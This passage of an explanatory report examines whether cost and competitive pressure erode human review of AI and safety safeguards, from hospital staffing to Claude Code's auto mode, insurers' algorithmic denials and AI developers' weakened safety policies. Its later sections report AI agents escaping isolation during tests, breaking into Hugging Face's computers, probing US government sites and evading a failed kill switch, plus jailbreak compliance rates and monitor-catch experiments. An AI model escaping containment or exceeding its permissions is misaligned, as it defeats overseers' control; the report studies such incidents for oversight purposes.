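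Those figures are predictions from a correlation. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better doctors or more money, and nobody observed deaths falling by these amounts after hospitals hired more nurses.

*The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes* (2012), by Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues, used a stronger design, comparing California hospitals that had to hire nurses to meet the new minimum with hospitals that already met it. Staffing improved at the hospitals that had to hire, but their rates of pressure sores and of deaths among patients who developed treatable complications did not improve relative to those at the other hospitals.

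Aiken's study suggests that nurses save lives, while Cook's suggests that this rule may have added nurses where they made little difference. Cook's study covers only two outcomes and could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that a rule can keep staff at work without measurably improving safety.

Nursing homes have been harder to regulate. In May 2024 the federal government required homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day and to have a registered nurse on site at all times. The industry objected that homes could not afford or find enough staff. The government estimated the cost at about $43 billion over ten years. A federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, Congress blocked their enforcement until late 2034, and the government repealed them in December 2025, before most homes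 had to comply.

The cost objection was serious because many nursing homes depend on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and can't raise the prices it pays. A staffing minimum for every home prevents careful homes from being undercut, but it doesn't give homes the money to comply.

### When removing a person was harmless

The number of people who remain matters a great deal. Suppose each checker catches 60% of the errors that reach them, like the reviewer in the earlier examples, and that the checkers make mistakes independently of one another.

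| People checking | Errors that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Three | 6 |
| Two | 16 |
| One | 40 |
| None | 100 |

Removing the third checker lets through about 10 more errors, removing the second 24 more, and removing the last 60 more. Real colleagues often share the same blind spots, so a second or third person probably catches fewer additional errors than the table shows. But each removal is still likely to let through more errors than the one before, which helps explain why airlines' safe removal of the flight engineer is weak evidence that they can remove the second pilot too.

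Removing the flight engineer also appears to have been harmless because manufacturers first automated much of the work, and the FAA tested whether two pilots could do the rest. The sensors meant to monitor a lone pilot are not yet as reliable as a colleague, and in the Citation jets, the training meant to replace a pilot failed. Lower pay for truck drivers came with no replacement safeguard, and it probably caused crashes that were hard to see in the national figures because those were improving.

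For train crews and nurses, the evidence doesn't settle whether cutting staff does harm. The decision then depends largely on who has to prove their case. EASA requires a second pilot until manufacturers can show that a plane is as safe without one. A company that employs people to review its AI's work usually doesn't have to show that it can do without them before dismissing them, so it can leave others to find out whether the reviewers were needed.

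## Whether businesses are removing human review from AI

Businesses are removing some human review from AI, but they more often move or reduce it than eliminate it. Programmers increasingly let AI act without asking first, then check the finished work themselves. Some companies that replaced customer service staff with AI have started hiring people again, and some health insurers' doctors have signed denials they barely had time to read. Price competition may have caused some of these changes, but nobody has separated its effect from those of better AI and overworked reviewers.

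Staff numbers alone can hide a loss of human review. Suppose ten clerks each check 50 AI decisions a day and spend nine minutes on each. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the company still wants a signature on every decision, the same ten clerks have only 54 seconds for each, and most of the review is gone. So besides removing, keeping or restoring review, a company can keep it in name while the time per case shrinks.

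### Coding agents that stop asking permission

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. It used to ask the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

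Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch closely, because a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The user sees an approval request only if the agent asks for one or the second system keeps blocking the agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode would add a check for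 those users.

People remain more involved in other products built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents, Anthropic estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. These figures are rough because an AI classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see any checks its customers made later.

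Many companies still have people review the finished code. At Adobe and at Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, agents work in auto mode and hand completed changes to engineers. One Nuro engineer lets the agent act alone on all his own coding but reads each review it writes of a colleague's code before it goes out, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The theory of erosion would predict that he would skip reading those reviews, because a mistake in them would affect somebody else.

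Google has kept people involved too. AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026 Google reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure covers help with making a change, so the other 12% may still have been reviewed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concluded that people remained involved as parts of AI research became automated.

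Review of finished code can still become less thorough. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. If the same people review those changes in the same number of hours, they have 20% less time for each one. Anthropic doesn't report review times, so this may not have happened.

### Customer service cuts that companies reversed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

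Klarna's reversal was only partial. By November 2025, the company said its AI was doing the work of 853 agents. The people the AI replaced had mostly answered customers rather than checked an AI's answers, so Klarna restored something closer to an appeals process than to human review of the AI's answers.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank apologized and said the employees could stay. Larger cuts have gone ahead elsewhere, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a report that the software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 support agents with AI.

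Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both reversed their decisions after problems that showed up quickly. A caller who can't get help complains the same day, and a bank can count the calls waiting. These reversals support the view that market forces protect human involvement where customers notice its absence, but they are weaker evidence that it is protected where customers never discover the errors.

### Doctors' signatures on insurers' refusals

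In July 2023 patients sued Cigna, an insurer whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, according to ProPublica. The patients argue that Cigna promised them a decision by a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Cigna says its system is simple sorting software that speeds up payment for common tests.

A similar lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care, for instance in a nursing home, after leaving the hospital. The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth relied on these estimates to stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides its staff and that doctors make the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those based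 on the insurance contract to proceed.

A doctor can approve every refusal and still add little oversight if the company discourages staff from disagreeing with the algorithm. The health news site STAT reported that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted 20-day stay, that allows a difference of less than five hours.

The families say that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were wrong, because UnitedHealth or a judge reversed them. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so nobody would review about 998 of every 1,000 refusals again. People with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals is probably below 90%, though it could still be high.

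A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth refused 22.7% of requests in 2022 for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020. The company was automating more of its reviews at the time. But insurers had relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, so some of the rise may have been a return to normal.

### Moderators and risk reviewers at Meta and TikTok

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to have employees assess the risks of most new features before release. In May 2025, NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex ones. In October 2025, it laid off staff in its risk department and said automation had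 reduced the need for them.

The software may label a risky feature as low-risk. Suppose 100 new features are risky and the software recognizes 95 of them. However carefully the experts study those 95, Meta will release the other five without human assessment.

Meta is also reducing the human role in finding and removing posts that break its rules. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside moderation companies as its AI improved, but that people would still make the most serious decisions. Meta reported that in early tests the AI found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made fewer mistakes. If those results hold up in daily use, some of the human review Meta is removing was worth less than it cost.

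TikTok put several hundred moderation jobs in London at risk in August 2025, and said automated systems already made 85% of its removals. It planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors, so part of the human review would continue. The announcement came about a week before the London moderators were due to vote on joining a union.

### One remote worker for 43 cars

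An employee who rides in a driverless taxi to monitor it costs about as much as a driver, so a company saves little on labor until it removes that employee. By March 2026, passengers in more than 20 cities could buy rides without a safety driver (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board.

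Companies still employ people to help driverless cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents advise the cars' software but don't drive. If every car were on the road at once, each could have an agent's full attention for at most 84 seconds an hour. If drivers and agents both cost $30 an hour, Waymo would pay $30 an hour per car for drivers and about 70 cents for remote agents.

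Remote agents can't fully replace an onboard monitor. The monitor watches the road the whole time and may catch a mistake that the car doesn't detect. An agent who responds to a car's requests can help only if the car detects a problem.

In November 2023 the head of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo's cars may need help less often than Cruise's did, or they may wait longer for it. Checking this requires data on how often the cars request help and how quickly they get it. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about the frequency of intervention and connection delays. The office argues that cars without a safety driver need much stricter standards for remote help than cars with one.

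About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses remote staff abroad, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Lower wages are an obvious reason to hire there, and they reduce the cost of oversight without reducing the number of people who do it. Waymo says all its agents must have driver's licenses and pass background checks.

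### Whether reviewers catch errors

Removing reviewers does little harm if they weren't catching anything. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 13.6% refused the command, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

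| Number of commands | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers' checks alongside auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89% to 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

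The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

This result affects whether the reviewer who costs $2 per output is worth paying for. If that reviewer caught 13.6% of errors instead of 60%, and the AI erred 2% of the time, each review would prevent an average of only $1.36 of loss, even counting everyone's losses. Dropping the review would then be efficient. But a company that discovers such a low catch rate could also try to improve the review, for instance by asking reviewers to make fewer, more important decisions.

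The experiment may make human review look worse than it is, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file disappeared. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers let the agent work for longer. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is the better option. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence that it can resist deliberate attacks.

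Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment's result. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous. Users also approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

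Experts can also accept an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes related research in which people came to rely on an AI that gave them direct answers. When it later made mistakes, they were less able to notice even obvious ones.

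Reviewers seem to do better when they judge a few substantial pieces of work than when they approve many single actions. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an AI agent that spent 11 hours looking for ways to speed up one of Google's programs. Engineers released two of its improvements and rejected four. A rejection doesn't always mean that the reviewer found an error, since a user may just prefer another plan, but it does show that these reviewers weren't approving everything automatically.

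In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents in a biology laboratory and concluded that oversight is effective only if the person understands the system, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in early enough to prevent harm. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per case can't see enough to judge it. An employee who must stay within 1% of an algorithm's estimate may spot a mistake but has little power to correct it. Adding more doctors or employees under the same conditions would probably catch few extra errors.

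### Why companies cut review

Price pressure is only one possible reason businesses cut human review. They may also cut it because better AI has made it unnecessary, because people respond too slowly to keep up with the AI, or because reviewers have more AI output than they can read.

| Case | What happened to human involvement | Evidence that price was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of single actions in Claude Code | Removed by default | Weak, since approvals interrupted work and caught little |
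| Google's code review | Kept | None |
| Klarna's customer service | Removed, then partly restored | Moderate, since its chief executive admitted focusing on cost |
| Cigna's medical review | Kept in name | Weak, since refusals save an insurer money with or without rivals |
| Meta's product risk reviews | Mostly automated | Weak, since users pay nothing |
| Tesla's onboard monitors | Removed from some rides | Plausible, since a monitor costs about as much as a driver |

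Slow human approval is a good explanation for the changes in software. An agent that works for a minute and then waits 30 seconds for approval is idle a third of the time. On an 11-hour overnight run, somebody would have to stay up to approve each step. A monopolist would have the same reason to stop requiring approval.

Better AI is also part of the reason people intervene less. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, but they didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users also gained trust and tried more ambitious tasks.

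Using a model with no rival firms, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows that a small change in an AI's ability can make a worker switch abruptly from doing a task by hand to handing it to the AI without checking the result. A sudden cut in human review is therefore not necessarily a sign of a price war.

Human review can also lapse because reviewers are overloaded, even if no one decides to drop it. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report on a discussion with managers in New Zealand. The person writing a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but AI has roughly reversed those shares. Tate and Yang say that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

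Reviewer overload may itself result from cost cutting. A senior manager at a multinational company told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A company that did this to match a rival's prices would overload its remaining reviewers, who might blame the volume of work even though price competition had caused the overload.

Klarna provides the most direct evidence of a cost motive, but a company can want to save money without facing price competition. Meta doesn't charge most of its users, and its operating margin was about 40% in 2025. Yet it automated most of its risk reviews, partly so that product teams could release features faster. Rivalry with TikTok may have made speed more valuable, but that is competition over products and attention rather than price. Commonwealth Bank announced a record annual profit within weeks of trying to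 cut its call center staff.

Government agencies don't compete on price. According to Tate and Yang, New Zealand's government expects AI to help make up for a much smaller public workforce. Spatola warns that American agencies that adopt AI to save time can leave officials with too little opportunity to question it. If agencies reduce human review as quickly as companies do, tight budgets or the technology itself would be a better explanation than competition.

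### A comparison that would isolate price

No published study appears to have measured whether price competition reduces human review of AI. Li and colleagues (2025) sometimes comes up in this debate, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe it as a study of companies under scrutiny over labor issues. These companies invested in AI automation but not in other information technology. This suggests that such scrutiny is another reason to cut staff, which could apply to TikTok's London moderators, but the study doesn't measure the effect of market competition.

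The closest evidence comes from car inspections. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, apparently because a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere next time. The government restricted what garages could charge, so competition can weaken a check even without a price war. But these customers wanted lenient inspectors, while most people who buy an AI's work would want someone to catch its mistakes.

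To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need similar companies that use the same AI for the same work but have different profit margins. Those differences would have to be unrelated to the AI or the quality of management. The studies of airline profits had the same problem.

Private Medicare plans might offer such a comparison. The government's payments to these plans depend partly on a benchmark that it sets for each county. Suppose it lowers the benchmark in some counties and leaves it unchanged in others, while an insurer uses the same software everywhere. If the time doctors spend reviewing each refusal falls from five minutes to three where the benchmark was lowered, and from five to four elsewhere, the extra minute lost in the first group is probably due to pressure on profits. Better AI or overload could explain the minute lost in both groups.

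This would measure financial pressure, which can exist without competition. To study competition, researchers could compare counties where a new insurer enters the market with similar counties where none does. Either test would be harder if an insurer's doctors worked as one national team, because pressure in one county would then affect reviews everywhere. Researchers would have to compare whole insurers by how many of their members lived in the affected counties.

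Researchers would also need to know how many errors the reviewers caught, since reviewers might be spending less time per case only because the software improved. They could plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Time per case should be easier to measure, but insurers rarely publish it. The public learned about Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case only because ProPublica obtained internal documents.

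## Whether AI developers have cut testing and safeguards

Since 2025 the leading AI developers have shortened some safety tests and weakened some written promises. In 2026 they also delayed models and paused training because of safety concerns. Competition probably contributed to the cuts. But these companies compete mainly to release the most capable model first, which threatens different safeguards than a price war would.

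### Prices, delays and the cost of safeguards

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In August 2025, it charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a far better model. The price of older abilities fell even faster. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

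The best models are still expensive. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the cost of 31 million tokens at about $1,250 at the top list prices of November 2026. That is about $40 per million, roughly what GPT-4 cost at launch. A developer can therefore avoid the price war while its model is better than its rivals', which gives it a strong reason to release the next one quickly.

Price competition mainly threatens safeguards that add to the cost of every answer. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of an AI filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous weapons. The filter raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 the company described a new version that added about 1% to that cost.

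Competition to release models sooner threatens safeguards that take time. Consider a hypothetical model that would bring in $500 million a month and use $200 million of computing a month, but that a rival will overtake in six months, whenever it is released. Each month that testing delays the release would lose the developer $300 million after computing costs.

| Safeguard | Cost over the six months |
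|---|---|
| The 2025 filter | $284 million |
| The 2026 filter | $12 million |
| One extra month of testing before release | $300 million |

The month of testing would cost less if the company's older model kept earning money in the meantime. Even so, the new filter is so cheap that a company in a hurry has much more to gain from cutting tests than from cutting the filter.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

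In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models, instead of months. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

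OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, confirms the shift to automation but gives no testing times. OpenAI says it releases models more often and needs tests that can keep pace. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower checks, such as expert probing or trials in a biology laboratory, follow if an internal safety group asks for them.

This is the clearest sign that a leading developer has reduced human review in its own testing. It is harder to say whether the change made the testing weaker. A good automated test may find in an hour what an expert would find in a week, but a few days of testing can't reveal a problem that takes people two months to discover. OpenAI could check by giving experts several more months with models that had already passed the quick tests and publishing what they found.

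### Promises that depend on rivals

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

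If every company followed this clause, none could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to wait for another to weaken its safeguards first. But if a company with no such rule released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the clause would let the others reduce theirs almost to the same level, as long as they believed the overall risk wouldn't rise much. Google also warned, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

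Anthropic made the biggest change. It had promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a plan for itself and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

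Anthropic has blamed competition for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, but neither statement mentions price.

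People disagree about how binding the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's lead author points out that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. The author accepts that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece replies that the old text read as unconditional.

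GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. The company also began publishing reports on the overall risk from its models, and its policy now provides for outside experts to review those reports.

An earlier, less noticed change did narrow a safeguard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to cover. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model that was already public. Those reasons may be sound, but the timing suggests that the company may have changed the standard so that it could meet it by the release date.

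Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has shown that it has the catastrophic risks under control.

This threshold may be near. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). But neither situation seems likely to apply. OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capability (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), so Anthropic probably doesn't have a clear lead. It would also be hard to show that every rival was safe. Anthropic may therefore cross the threshold without having promised to delay anything, though it writes that it would strongly consider pausing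 anyway.

### Pauses and withheld models

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back in 2026 even though their promises had become weaker. In April, Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI held back later, after an accident. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its AI agents escaped the system meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking skills and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

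*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical", the company's highest danger rating for hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards, so the pause seems partly due to a written rule. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out the stronger safeguards the rating required.

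On September 20 another research model found a gap in the defenses around its training environment and got out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, before resuming, the company moved this work offline and had its strongest models search for ways out. By November it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

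During the September pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so it lost only weeks of sales.

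Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

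Both companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. According to Parekh, Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources and reported that many staff at the two companies now consider their strongest internal models too dangerous to release. Keeping a model from customers costs sales, so this is evidence of restraint. But an unreleased model can still do harm, because the company can use it for research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the model that escaped in September was also internal.

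A company that lacks the computing power to serve all its customers gives up less revenue by delaying another model. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in early September because Astra was using so much of its capacity.

### What caused the restraint

Customers seem to have had little to do with it. Only weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve, so the incident hadn't driven many customers away. If many had left, that would have supported the view that market forces protect safeguards.

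Accidents better explain OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI paused training twice, each time after an escape, and named the escapes as reasons. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. This kind of restraint begins only after something has gone wrong, and it may fade if no more accidents happen.

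Employees also influenced how cautious companies were. Beaumont attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers, and Siddiqui links the company's caution to resignations and public warnings from former staff. Amodei describes deliberately using recruitment to encourage responsible practices at other companies. Recruits often say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

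This competition for scarce researchers protects safeguards, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The competition would also do little for the human reviewers discussed in earlier sections, because a company that can easily replace its claims staff has less reason to worry about what they think of its safeguards.

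The role of governments is less clear. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government asked it to. California and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit them. But OpenAI chose to pause in September while President Trump was telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

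The companies themselves doubt that voluntary restraint can last. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively and wants all developers to accept the same limits. Leading companies stand to benefit from rules that also slow the rivals behind them, but both companies accepted some delay before any such rules existed, which makes their warnings more believable.

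Developers that make safety promises under pressure can also deliver less than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside safety researchers the same access as employees. When OpenAI introduced its safety program in November, many researchers said it fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

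### Which developers are most exposed

Rose found that low profits were associated with more accidents mainly at small airlines. If AI developers are similar, small and unprofitable ones are likely to cut safeguards first. This is a hypothesis with little evidence behind it.

Companies that sell access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, face the most direct price competition. Several of them may offer the same model, so they have little except price and speed to compete on. A hypothetical company that spends $80 on computing and $15 on everything else for every $100 of revenue makes a $5 profit. Anthropic's 2025 filter would turn that profit into a loss of about $14, while a filter as cheap as the 2026 version would reduce it to $4.20. But even a cheap filter offers limited protection for open-weight models, because users can download them and run them without it.

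Financial pressure alone can't explain the results of a January 2025 test in which researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to trick several models with 50 harmful requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that cost about one twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's o1. R1 complied with all the requests, and an early version of o1 with 26%, which seems to support the hypothesis that price competition weakens safeguards. But Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the hugely profitable Meta, complied with 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%.

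Both rich and unprofitable developers have released models before publishing safety reports on them. In March 2025 Google released a test version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its report. That July xAI, a young company that was losing a great deal of money, released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

Selling shares to the public may put new pressure on large developers. Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026, and announced its six-week delay 11 days later. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors didn't immediately punish the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay had not yet affected any reported profits. The airlines Madsen studied had the most accidents when their results were very close to their profit targets, so a harder test will come when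 Anthropic can meet a quarterly forecast only by releasing a model before its safety staff have finished testing it.

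## Which regulatory structures kept safeguards in place

AI developers have so far kept safeguards in place mostly by choice. Airlines, truckers, railroads and nuclear operators also had to answer to inspectors, licensing officials and sometimes their own rivals. The best evidence that outside checks work comes from workplace inspections in the United States and pollution audits in India. The evidence from aviation, trucking and rail is weaker, because technology and the firms' finances were changing while the government tightened the rules.

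A regulator can discourage firms from cutting a safeguard by penalizing those that do. It can also make the safeguard easier to keep by requiring every competitor to pay for it, so that no firm wins customers by dropping it.

### One standard for small and large airlines

In 1978, the year Congress deregulated the airlines, the government overhauled the safety rules for commuter airlines. Savage lists new requirements for pilot qualifications and training, maintenance, and safety equipment. But planes with 30 seats or fewer still came under looser rules than larger ones.

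That boundary gave small planes a cost advantage. If the stricter rules added $4 to the cost of carrying each passenger, an airline with 30-seat planes could undercut an equally efficient rival with 40-seat planes by $4 on the same route. In 1997 the FAA lowered the boundary to 10 seats, which put more than 98% of commuter flying under the large airlines' rules and removed most of the advantage.

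Between 1992 and 1996, planes under the looser rules had 1.06 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.34 under the stricter rules. The rules may explain only part of this gap, since the planes also differed. Some commuter airlines chose to follow the stricter rules before they had to, and they were probably the more careful airlines.

The effect of the 1997 change is even harder to measure. Afterward the looser rules covered only the smallest planes, which mostly fly in remote and difficult places, so the accident rates before and after are for different kinds of airlines. Commuter flying became much safer after 1978, but Savage attributes most of the improvement to larger turboprop planes.

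### When the FAA fell behind

The FAA can ground an airline, which threatens even a nearly bankrupt one because an airline that can't fly earns nothing. But the FAA first has to find a problem, and after deregulation it had fewer inspectors per airline. The ratio fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, while the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148. Most of the drop happened because there were more airlines, since the ratio would have fallen to about 1.6 even if the FAA had kept all its inspectors.

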